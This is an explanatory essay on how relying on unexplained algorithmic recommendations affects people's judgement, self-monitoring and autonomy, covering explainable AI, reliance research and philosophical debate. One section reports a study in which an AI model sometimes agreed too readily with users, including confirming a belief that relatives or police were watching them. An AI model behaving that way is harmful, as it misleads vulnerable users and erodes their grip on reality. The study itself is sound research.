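# Human autonomy and self-monitoring when people rely on unexplained algorithmic decisions

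## What does it mean to rely on a decision nobody explains?

People in business, medicine, finance and government act every day on numbers and recommendations from computer systems whose reasons they cannot see or weigh. One system predicts how much of a product a shop will sell, and another estimates the chance that a borrower will default. Psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers study how this reliance affects people's judgement, their ability to notice their own mistakes and their control over their decisions.

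A sales planner at a furniture chain has to order garden chairs for April. She expects to sell about 1,000, but the forecasting model predicts 1,400. Last April's sales included a one-off promotion, and the model may have counted those sales as ordinary demand. Or it may have picked up a trend that she missed. If a colleague had forecast 1,400, she could ask why and they would probably settle the matter in five minutes, but she cannot ask the model. The order closes at noon, so she has to accept 1,400, keep 1,000 or enter something in between. Whatever she enters, she will not know why the two forecasts differed.

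Specialists in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of such systems understandable to people, call hers a "Why not" question. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) includes it in a catalogue of user questions. A user asks it to find out why the prediction differs from the one they expected or wanted.

### Where the opacity comes from

A system is opaque to its users when they have no access to the reasons for its outputs. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) gives a more exact definition, in which a system is opaque to a person to the extent that the person is in no position to grasp what caused its outputs. Grasping a cause means knowing what produced the output and how the output would have changed had that been different. This doesn't require knowing how the system works inside, just as anyone can learn that turning a knob makes a radio louder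 without knowing the circuit. Similarly, the planner would understand a good deal if she learned that the forecast drops to 1,050 when the promotion is removed from the data, even if she never saw the code.

Opacity in this sense comes in degrees and depends on the observer. A forecast can be fairly clear to the statistician who built the model and opaque to the planner who has to use it. Vaassen separates three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy. The vendor of the forecasting software may treat its method as a trade secret, and some organisations do not even disclose that they use such software. The second is lack of training. The planner might be free to download the technical manual but unable to understand it because she never studied the statistics it uses. The third is complexity. In machine learning, a program adjusts a very large number of internal values over many rounds of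 trial and error, and even the engineers who set it up may be unable to follow in full how those values combine to produce a forecast of 1,400.

The remedies differ accordingly. A regulator can order a vendor to disclose its method, and a course can teach the planner some statistics, but neither helps much with a model that its own builders cannot follow. If a firm published every internal value of such a model, the model would no longer be secret, but the planner would understand its decisions no better.

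A record of accuracy is not an explanation either. If the planner knows that the model's forecasts missed by 12 per cent on average last year, she can better judge how far to rely on the model in general, but that figure doesn't help her find out what went into its forecast for this chair after that promotion.

Critics of the demand for transparency point out that people are opaque too. Vaassen cites Zerilli and colleagues, who observe that we rely on judges and committees without deeply understanding how their brains work, and London, who observes that doctors use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully understands. Both observations are correct, and they count against anyone who demands the complete workings of a system. They count less against the planner, who would be content with a coarse reason that a person can act on. A hiring committee can at least give a reason of that kind, such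 as that a candidate's references were unconvincing.

### Advice, delegation and the people affected

The planner still decides on the order. Her software provides decision support. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) describes this as the AI supplying predictions, explanations or both while a human makes the final decision. Under delegation, the system decides and acts, and a person at most supervises. If the furniture chain delegated its ordering, the software would send the order to the supplier overnight and the planner would find it in a log the next morning.

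Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, distinguish handing over a whole task from taking advice, since the system may also plan the steps and carry them out. In their example, an invented user named Maya has an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for her. Before finishing her coffee, she approves four pieces of its work with a tap, including a reply to her landlord and a cheaper flight. She hesitates when the agent then offers to adjust the schedule of her blood-pressure medication and negotiate her pay with her manager. She could approve these with a tap too, but she would be giving up much more.

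There are many levels of reliance between taking advice and delegating fully, partly because a decision has several parts. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) includes a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens that separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing it. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. The planner's software acquires and analyses information almost alone, proposes a decision and implements nothing.

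Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, build a ladder out of the roles that remain for the user:

- An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and acts over long stretches.
- An approver signs off on what the agent proposes to do.
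- An observer watches.

Feng and colleagues' main claim is that an agent's level of autonomy is a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a rather weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They use "autonomy" to mean the extent to which developers designed the agent to run without its user. Human autonomy is a person's control over her own decisions, and giving a machine more autonomy may reduce it.

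The person who uses a system is often not the person whose life it affects. A bank officer, for example, uses a credit score to decide whether an applicant gets a loan. The applicant is the decision subject, a term that *Information That Matters* (2024) uses alongside "domain expert users". Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, make the same distinction between operators, such as doctors and bankers, and subjects, such as patients and customers. Operators know their field well but the technology poorly, and they want help with a decision. Subjects, who typically know little of either, want to understand what happened to them and perhaps to contest it. An explanation that helps the bank officer decide whether to follow the score may therefore be useless to the applicant, who needs to know what to change before applying again. One person can also be both operator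 and subject, such as a patient who types her own symptoms into a diagnostic app.

### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Reliance, which is a behavior, is easy to confuse with trust, which is an attitude. A planner may distrust a model but still accept its figure because time is short. For this reason, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes the two and defines how reliance can go wrong based on what the person did and whether the advice was correct.

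| | The person follows the system | The person rejects the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The system is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The table fits yes-or-no decisions best. A forecast is seldom simply right or wrong, so for the planner "right" must mean something like "closer to actual sales than her own figure". She can also choose a figure between her own and the model's. And she can reject a bad forecast but still order the wrong number. If the shops sell 1,900 chairs, she was right to doubt the model's 1,400, but her own order of 1,000 was even further off.

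The box marked "appropriate reliance" has a subtler problem. A planner who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten, without ever distinguishing good recommendations from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis adopt a stricter standard from Schemmer and colleagues, under which people rely appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

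Agreement is poor evidence of that ability. If the planner had already arrived at 1,400 on her own, her accepting 1,400 would not show how she treats advice. Many experiments therefore ask people for an answer, show them the system's answer, and then let them revise their own. On a yes-or-no question, the stricter standard counts only cases where the person and the system initially disagree. Someone who starts out wrong and switches to the correct advice has relied correctly on the system, and someone who starts out right and rejects incorrect advice has relied correctly on herself.

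### Monitoring and control

The planner has to choose at noon, before anyone knows which row of the table she is in. She won't learn how many chairs sold until May, so she can rely only on her own sense of how good her figure is and how good the model's figure is likely to be.

Psychologists study this capacity as metacognition, or cognition about cognition. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) describes it as the skills people use to plan their mental effort, identify their errors, revise their strategies and accept or reject their conclusions. The standard analysis, *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), divides thinking into two levels. At the object level, a person does the task, such as recalling last April's sales. The meta-level holds a working model of how that task is going. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control sends commands back down to start, continue or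 stop an action. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control needs monitoring because speaking alone brings in no information.

They proposed studying where people's reports about their own minds are accurate and where they are distorted, as an optics researcher would study a telescope, without assuming that people monitor themselves well. One way to do this is to compare how confident people say they are with how often they are right.

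In the planner's case, monitoring means noticing whether her 1,000 rests on a definite memory of the promotion or is just the number she always enters. Control is what she does next, such as ringing a store manager, pulling up the old sales records, changing her figure or leaving it. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, apply the same two terms to people who use AI. They argue that insensitive monitoring leads to poor control, because a person who feels sure has no prompt to check and so stops looking or acts too soon.

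Monitoring and control can each fail separately. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models based on the Nelson and Narens scheme, distinguishes monitoring without control from control without monitoring. For example, a planner might feel uneasy about a forecast of 1,400 but accept it because an override means filling in a form. When her unease is justified, she is overrelying on the forecast. Another planner might cut every forecast by a tenth on principle, which spoils the good ones.

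Relying on a system also means having to monitor something other than oneself. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026), a framework for teaching students to reason with generative AI, describes this as using the same processes as self-monitoring to judge an outside source, whose competence differs from the person's own and is hidden from her. The planner has some sense of when her own memory is shaky, but she has no such sense for the model, and it gives no reasons that might help her judge.

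### What might count as an explanation

Developers have several ways of supplying the missing reasons. For the chair forecast they would look like this:

- An interpretable model is simple enough for the planner to follow the computation herself, for instance last April's sales plus 5 per cent.
- A feature attribution gives each input a share of the result, so that she might see "last April's sales: +350".
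- Similar examples are past cases that resemble the present one, such as three earlier Aprils and what the shops sold in each.
- A counterfactual states a change to the inputs that would have changed the output: without the promotion, 1,050.
- Written reasoning is an account in ordinary sentences, which a language model can print along with its answer.

With an interpretable model, the planner can read the model that produced the forecast. Feature attributions, similar examples and counterfactuals are usually post-hoc explanations, generated after the fact for a model that remains just as complex. Some attribution tools, for example, fit a simpler model that imitates the original and then describe the simpler one. Post-hoc explanations may therefore not be faithful, meaning that they may not describe what actually produced the output. The same problem arises with written reasoning, even when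 it appears before the answer, because a plausible chain of steps need not be the one that led to the answer.

Dhar and colleagues recommend counterfactuals for operators and subjects, and see attribution scores mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. They also describe mechanistic interpretability, a newer line of work in which researchers trace the internal structures that drive a model's outputs. This method examines a model's workings in the most depth, but for now it is most useful to people who build models and would offer little to a planner with a deadline in a few hours.

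### Two questions that are easy to run together

Suppose the chain gives the planner an explanation with every forecast. One could judge whether the explanations help by checking whether her orders now come closer to actual sales, or by asking whether the orders are still her own, shaped by her knowledge and reasons. People who call for explanations often want both accuracy and autonomy, and speak as if one would bring the other.

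Steyvers and Kumar consider only accuracy. They acknowledge that when a system is more accurate than the people it advises, those people can improve simply by always following it, and it becomes hard to justify involving a human at all, except on legal or ethical grounds. The best outcome for accuracy is complementarity, also known as human–AI synergy, in which person and system together do better than either would alone. Without it, accuracy alone is no reason to keep the human planner.

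Vaassen considers the people being decided about, using an imaginary system called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job from a questionnaire. Vaassen stipulates that it is the most reliable selector available. Yet if applicants cannot find out what counts in their favour, they cannot prepare, choose a course of study with the job in mind or work on a weakness. They have less power to shape their own lives, even though the system makes no mistakes. This argument concerns people subject to decisions and would need further work to apply to users, since the planner's career does not depend on the chair forecast. But it does establish that a system's reliability cannot settle whether people keep their autonomy, which philosophers usually take to require both competence and values of one's own.

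A person can also make her own decision and get a bad result. If a planner ignores the model and orders 1,000 chairs for reasons she can state, the decision is hers, but she may run out of stock by the middle of the month.

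## Does acting on unexplained advice make a person less autonomous?

Philosophers who worry most about opaque systems tend to think of the person a decision affects, while those who defend relying on such systems tend to think of the person who takes the advice. When a bank considers a loan, the first person is the applicant and the second is the manager who uses a risk score to decide.

### The applicant

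Vaassen's argument about GOV-1, the imaginary selector for government jobs, is an argument about applicants. It has four steps:

1. People govern their lives partly by planning, which includes acting now to influence important decisions that others will make about them later.
2. To do this, they need to know what those decisions depend on.
3. When a system is opaque to them, they do not know this.
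4. Opaque systems that make life-changing decisions therefore reduce the autonomy of the people affected.

Step 3 follows from Vaassen's definition of opacity. Step 1 covers only part of what philosophers mean by autonomy, though Vaassen can cite several who tie autonomy to long-term control over one's life. The argument depends mostly on Step 2, and a refused loan is a good case for testing that step.

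Suppose a baker applies for a loan to buy a second oven, and the bank's system rejects her without giving a reason. She could pay off her credit card, ask for less or wait a year, but each option has a drawback and she would be guessing at what would help. If she learns that owing 3,000 less would have got her approved, she can work out how long paying that off would take and whether the oven is worth it. Researchers call such information recourse, meaning advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) traces one defence of recourse to Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, who argue that it is a basic good for anyone who acts over time because it lets people reach their goals by more than luck.

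An applicant may be unable to change the factor that decided her loan. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out that loan decisions typically rest on credit history and job status, which applicants generally cannot change. This is slightly overstated, since people do pay off debts, but a baker whose credit history is too short can only wait. Vaassen's argument still holds in a weaker form. If the baker knows that the bank will refuse her for the next three years, she gains no power over its decision, but she can plan around it by renting an oven or finding a partner, and stop applying every spring.

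Or suppose the system marked her down because many borrowers in her neighbourhood default. She wants the bank to admit that it is wrong about her, not advice on moving house. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contesting a decision. Recourse assumes that the refusal was correct and helps the applicant become someone who would repay, whereas an applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid all along. Knowing what a decision depends on therefore helps an applicant reapply more than it helps her contest a refusal. In an example from *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a lender cites a short credit history and a high ratio of debt to income, so the applicant knows why she was refused but still has no way to probe whether the decision was correct.

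Recourse, or advice on how to get a decision reversed, also helps only with a goal the person already has. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that recourse usually starts after someone has chosen a goal, such as getting credit. Advice on how to qualify for a loan doesn't tell a baker whether she should borrow at all.

The argument applies to people as well as computers, and Vaassen accepts that a committee that kept its criteria secret would do the same harm. The proposed remedy is modest. Someone varies the inputs and reports which changes reliably affect the outputs. Applicants would need several options, because the easiest change differs from person to person. For example, some families may find it easier to earn more than to move to another postcode.

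### The manager

The bank manager can reject the score, so it is harder to argue that using it makes her less autonomous. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, argue that decision support can still reduce her autonomy within her area of work, even if the rest of her life is unchanged. They consider her competence and her authenticity separately.

Buijsman and colleagues begin their argument about competence with ordinary tools. Someone who picks up a damaged shovel can see or feel the damage. A radiologist notices when a patient fails to hold their breath, and pauses the scan. Such signals prompt people to stop working by habit and examine the tool. AI systems mostly lack them. An object recogniser that relies too heavily on colour may mistake other bright yellow things for bananas without giving any sign of the error. The user's metacognition then has no signal to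 respond to, so she feels no doubt when it would be useful. She cannot tell which of her decisions serve her own aims, which Buijsman and colleagues count as a loss of competence.

Buijsman and colleagues find a loss by comparing the manager with someone who follows the system only when it is right, a standard almost everybody falls short of. She may still be deciding better, by her own standards, than she would alone. They also allow that some losses don't matter, such as when a programmer can no longer write code unaided but produces better code with help. Their argument is convincing as a case that she could be using the system better, but less so as a case that she was better off without it, unless her skills fade over the years, which is a separate question.

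On this account, the doctor needs a warning more than a reason. Buijsman and colleagues suggest alerting users when a case looks unlike the system's training data, or when the system has ignored something relevant. For example, NarxCare, a program that predicts whether patients who ask for opioids may be addicted, searches their medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. If the doctor could see that a vet had prescribed the painkillers, she could disregard the prediction without knowing how the program arrived at it. Buijsman and colleagues expect such warnings to help, but acknowledge that evidence is still lacking.

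NarxCare also illustrates a threat to autonomy that neither warnings nor explanations would remove. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises get labelled as overprescribers and risk losing their licences, so a doctor could fully understand the prediction, disagree with it and still comply.

### Acting against one's own values

Buijsman and colleagues argue that authenticity allows people's values to change, but requires at least that they can notice the change and judge whether it suits them. Decision support may shift values without people noticing. In a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards leaned the same way. Only 10 per cent noticed the slant when it matched their existing view, and 30 per cent when it contradicted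 it. In a 2023 experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had classified medical images with a biased system kept making its errors after it was removed.

These results don't establish the conclusion. They show mistakes about images, which are not values, and opinions given at the end of an experiment, which may not last. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they are postulating the next step, in which small shifts accumulate over repeated use until a person holds values she would not have endorsed.

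A person's values can also stay the same while her decisions depart from them. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, uses Brink's definition of authenticity as acting on ideals that one sincerely accepts at the time. Karlan's main example is Hallie, a hiring manager committed to treating applicants fairly. She uses a filtering program to cut over 250 applications to 15, interviews six people and hires one who does well. If the program favoured some groups over others, as Karlan thinks likely, she has betrayed her commitment without knowing it. In another version, a human assistant makes the first cut. Hallie notices a pattern in the names and colleges, asks about it, hears that the assistant wants "the right kind of people", and throws the list out. In the software version, she questions the company and is told that its method is a business secret.

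In another version, Hallie does not care about fairness and is happy with the assistant's list. Her decision is authentic, but Karlan sees nothing else good about it. So authenticity is at most one good among several. Karlan also distinguishes authenticity from autonomy, because a person can freely choose to go against her own values. Buijsman and colleagues instead treat authenticity as one half of autonomy.

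The definition gives an odd result in one of Karlan's medical cases. A doctor who is committed to following her patients' wishes must treat an unconscious woman who has no relatives to ask, so the doctor relies on a program that predicts what such patients would want. The prediction is wrong, and the patient wakes to a life she would have refused. Karlan calls the doctor's decision blameless but inauthentic, because she can reasonably regret that her action did not match her values. But one could equally say that she acted on her values and had bad luck. If every honest mistake about the facts makes a decision inauthentic, then "inauthentic" covers much more than being untrue to oneself.

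Karlan expects the danger to be greatest when a decision is complex, the system is opaque, and the user knows little about such systems and relies on one substantially but still decides for herself. Fast trading doesn't meet the last condition, because a program that makes hundreds of trades a second leaves its supervisor no time to decide anything. A trade she dislikes is hardly her own act, so Karlan suggests there may be little wrong with relying on algorithms there. This is plausible for single trades. But somebody chose the program, and Karlan notes that the real question in such markets is which algorithm to use. That choice can go against a trader's values as easily as Hallie's did.

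### In defence of not knowing why

Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, considers a bank manager much like the one above and doesn't think it is automatically wrong for her to follow a score that nobody can explain. She takes part in a division of deliberative labour, in which some people or systems do the thinking and others act on it. Patients rely on doctors in this way, and courts sometimes adopt another court's conclusion without examining its reasoning because they doubt their own expertise in the matter.

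Ferreira distinguishes knowing conformity from mere conformity. A child who avoids the stove because she knows it burns conforms knowingly, while one who avoids it only because her parents told her to merely conforms, though neither gets burnt. Similarly, a bank manager could work out for herself whether a business will earn enough to repay its loan, or she could follow a system that compares it with past borrowers. If the system sorts applicants well enough, the bank and the businesses both get what they want.

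Ferreira then asks what would happen if people refused to conform to processes they don't understand. Each person could reach only the goals that her own knowledge allows. They would lose the benefits of the processes that work and gain nothing in return. People who follow a process that doesn't work will fail, but Ferreira argues that they would have failed without it too.

That last claim is doubtful, because the manager has other choices besides following the system and being helpless. She could read the baker's accounts, visit the shop and call a supplier. If the system does worse than she would by these means, following it harms both the bank and the baker. Ferreira concedes that a bad process may do more damage than none, but replies that one can just as easily imagine the reverse. So somebody has to check whether the particular process is better than none.

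Ferreira assumes that the process works, and holds that people can judge an inscrutable process only by its results. A bank sees only some of the results of its loan decisions. It finds out which borrowers default, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could test this by lending to a few low scorers, though a branch manager could hardly do so on her own initiative. Ferreira also admits that someone who merely conforms to guidance will struggle when she has to go beyond it. For example, she may learn that customer reviews matter but still not know how much weight to give them.

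London made a related case for medicine in 2019, pointing out that doctors use treatments nobody fully understands. Aspirin, for example, relieved pain for decades before anyone knew how. As *“Just” Accuracy?* presents the argument, using such treatments need not compromise doctors' practice or their patients' entitlements. What matters most is that someone has tested the treatment, and London applies the same standard to AI. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View", as opposed to the "Explanation View".

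*Putting explainable AI in context* reports two objections to relying on unexplained systems. Grote and Berens object that machine learning detects correlations but not causes, which makes an uninterpretable system dangerous and could make patients trust their doctors less. Rudin argues that an interpretable model could in principle replace any inexplicable one, so nobody would have to choose between accuracy and explanation. London answers that interpretable models often take far longer to train. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue that a doctor with good evidence of a system's reliability still does not know that its output is true, because for all he can tell it could easily be false. The same argument might apply to a doctor who relies on a blood test with the same error rate, unless he has learned how the test tends to go wrong, as radiologists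 have with their scanners.

London's view requires tests on cases like those the program will be used on. Ferreira mentions skin-cancer programs that had linked cancer with the presence of a ruler in the photograph, because rulers more often lie next to lesions that turn out to be cancerous. Such a program could score well on one clinic's pictures and badly on another's. An explanation might reveal the reliance on rulers, but so would a trial on photographs without them, if someone thought to run it. Testing can therefore serve the purpose London gives it, though explanations may help testers decide what to look for. An individual doctor can seldom test the program or obtain an explanation of it, and has to trust whoever did.

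None of this answers Vaassen, who already grants that the system is reliable. London and Ferreira defend people who use a system, and the baker is not one of them. The same problem arises in hospitals. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes over withdrawing treatment often arise because families do not know whether the doctors think it is hopeless or are rationing it. A more accurate prognosis would not resolve that uncertainty.

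### Are people any easier to see into?

Defenders of opaque systems also argue that people are opaque too, and often do not know their own reasons. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, calls this the equal opacity argument and attributes it to Zerilli and colleagues and to Buckner. Its best-known evidence comes from choice blindness experiments by Johansson and colleagues. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Defenders of opaque systems conclude that if we accept the reasons people invent after the fact, we should accept invented reasons from machines.

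Peters replies that a stated reason also works as a commitment. A recruiter who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience has told everyone what to expect of her. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, colleagues will call her inconsistent, so she has an incentive to make her stated reason true from then on. Peters points to follow-up studies in which participants who later saw the same two faces tended to choose the one they had defended rather than the one they had first picked. In a study of political attitudes by Strandberg and colleagues, opinions people had adopted through the same kind of trick persisted a week later, especially among those who had argued for them.

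A program that produces explanations for a separate model does not change how that model makes decisions. Suppose a system predicts who will reoffend, and the explainer cites age when the system is really using ethnicity. The explanation will stay false until a programmer intervenes.

This difference matters to the baker. If a loan officer blames her debts for the refusal, paying them off should count in her favour when she reapplies, even if they were not the true reason this time. But the officer's commitment to that reason in later decisions doesn't help her contest the first refusal, because it cannot make the original explanation true. It is also unclear how often people keep such commitments. Peters infers that they mostly do, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. But hardly anyone compares a loan officer's decisions over time, so inconsistencies may go unnoticed. Peters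 knew of no study that had tested whether human or machine explanations better predict later decisions, and claims only that people are sometimes more transparent.

Language models have since made the contrast less clear, because a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can be influenced by what it has written. But giving one customer a reason does not ordinarily commit the model to treating the next customer the same way.

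### Signs of lost autonomy in real conversations

Most of these arguments rest on invented cases or short experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of the problem in ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, an AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Both lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers or acts against her values. Deferring to the assistant does not count in itself, and neither does losing a skill she can do without. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values or does next, the team mainly measured whether a conversation could distort the user's picture of reality, her value judgements or her actions. They used one language model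 to screen out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one to grade the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On the scale for actions, occasionally asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of one's life counts as severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common when the subject was personal. They appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software development,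 the largest category of use.

In the cases of potential reality distortion, the assistant most often erred by agreeing too readily, such as by confirming a user's belief that relatives or the police were secretly watching them. When users delegated actions to it, the assistant typically wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, which users seemed to send unchanged. Users usually asked for this and seldom pushed back. Missing explanations were not the main problem in these cases.

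Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found users acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and acting against their own values in 0.018 per cent. Some users who had sent messages written by the assistant regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers think these figures are probably minimums, because many people who regret something never tell the assistant. The figures could also be too high, because a few false alarms can inflate the count of such rare events. The grading model came within one level of human raters over 95 per cent of the time, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. The study also covers a single company's product and treats each conversation separately, so it cannot track anyone's values over months, which is needed to test Buijsman and colleagues' prediction.

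A second sample covered more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over that period. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. The models changed, but the people who leave ratings and what they are willing to confide may have changed too. Users gave conversations with such potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values, often with signs of regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false.

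## How do people decide how far to follow a system they cannot inspect?

A planner or doctor who cannot see a system's reasons still has to decide how far its output should change her mind. Psychologists study this with judge–advisor experiments, in which people revise an answer after seeing advice from a person or a program. Researchers express how far people move as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

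Suppose a planner expects to sell 100 parasols, the model forecasts 140, and she settles on 110. She has moved 10 of the 40 units between her figure and the model's, so the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. People occasionally move away from the advice or overshoot it, and researchers usually cap the resulting weights.

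The measure works badly when the two figures are close. If the planner had started at 138 and rounded up to 140, she would score a full 1 for a trivial change, and if she had started at 140, the formula would divide by zero. The measure also records only how far she moved. Judging whether she moved too far or not far enough requires knowing how accurate each estimate is likely to be.

### The best weight

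Suppose that the planner's errors have a typical spread (standard deviation) of 20 parasols and the model's a spread of 10. Suppose also that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so that her being too high on one product says nothing about whether the model is too high on it as well. If she gives the model a weight of *w*, she gives her own figure 1 − *w*, and the variance of her final error (the square of its spread) is:

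(1 − *w*)² × own variance + *w*² × system variance

This is smallest when:

*w* = own variance / (own variance + system variance)

Here that comes to 400 / (400 + 100), or 0.8. The best final estimate is therefore 100 + 0.8 × 40, or 132.

| Weight on the model | Final estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 110 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 | 132 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 140 | 10.0 |

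The planner's own guess is useful even though its errors are twice as large as the model's, because some of her errors cancel some of the model's. But averaging the two guesses equally is worse here than copying the model.

When two advisers are equally good, the formula gives a weight of 0.5. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, therefore use simple averaging as the standard for advice from one randomly chosen person. They report that people typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way toward the advice.

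Both assumptions can fail. If the model has mistaken a promotion for ordinary demand, its forecast is too high, and the planner should correct it before weighing it against her own guess. Independence is also doubtful when she and the model have both studied last April's sales. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the model's forecast in this example would rise to 1, because her guess would no longer add anything. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats this overlap as central. In its model, whether an AI helps depends mainly on two forces, one of which is how much information the AI adds to what the person already has. People may also combine the two sources badly, for instance by treating overlapping information as if it were independent, which is called correlation neglect.

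A planner can learn the spread of a model's errors from its past forecasts without knowing how it works. But if she doesn't know what information the model used, it is much harder for her to judge how far that information overlaps with her own.

### Too little and too much

People rarely do this arithmetic, and three older lines of research describe how they depart from it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the first its name. In its first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers for a business school and predicted from real applications how well past students had done. They then chose whether their own forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus on ten further students. Before choosing, some had seen how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, some had seen the results of their own, some had seen both and some neither.

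The model was more accurate than the participants, but those who had seen its results were less likely to choose it. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 on average on a five-point scale, compared with just over 3 among those who had not seen its results. Seeing their own results did not reliably lower people's confidence in themselves, even though they made larger errors than the model. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who dismisses a 20-minute delay caused by their own detour, but may stop using the satnav if it chose the detour.

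The pattern also appeared when people predicted how US states ranked for airline passengers, where human forecasters' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

In earlier studies, participants had to accept the model's forecasts for every round or for none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) later found that people will use an algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. So some of the earlier participants' reluctance to use the model may have been reluctance to give up all say in the result.

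Logg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, and called it algorithm appreciation. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses an average of 45% of the way toward it, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The same preference appeared when people predicted the positions of songs in the charts and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, and the researchers on average expected people to prefer the human advice.

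The participants knew they were dealing with an algorithm but almost nothing else about it, so the extra weight they gave it must have come from their general idea of what algorithms are good at.

The two findings are compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants generally had more confidence in the model than in themselves until they saw it make mistakes, and Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm's record. People's preference for an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it is compared with. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing any results, 88 per cent of participants preferred the algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66 per cent preferred it to their own. Some apparent distrust of algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own opinion. This attachment may be stronger among experts. Seventy US national security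 professionals gave less weight to advice than lay participants did, whatever its source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts of three events were less accurate than the lay group's.

"Appreciation" also overstates a weight of 0.45. In a follow-up, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the algorithm had averaged the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave that average a weight of 0.34, although the best weight would be very close to 1 if those people's errors were independent.

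Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. In an early experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick put 80 students in a basic flight simulator, half with an automated aid and half with only the flight instruments. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those without it. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, from the same line of research, compared people with and without an aid on the same events. The aid caused errors of omission, but people who had it did modestly better on the events where it worked properly. Whether an aid is worth having therefore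 depends on how often it fails and how serious a missed problem would be.

People in a judge–advisor experiment always receive advice, so they cannot make an error of omission, which means missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. They also have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which gives them something to defend. People in the simulator did not have to write down their own reading of the instruments before looking at the aid. This difference probably partly explains why judge–advisor studies find people clinging to their own view, while simulator studies find them neglecting to form one.

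### The same weight every time

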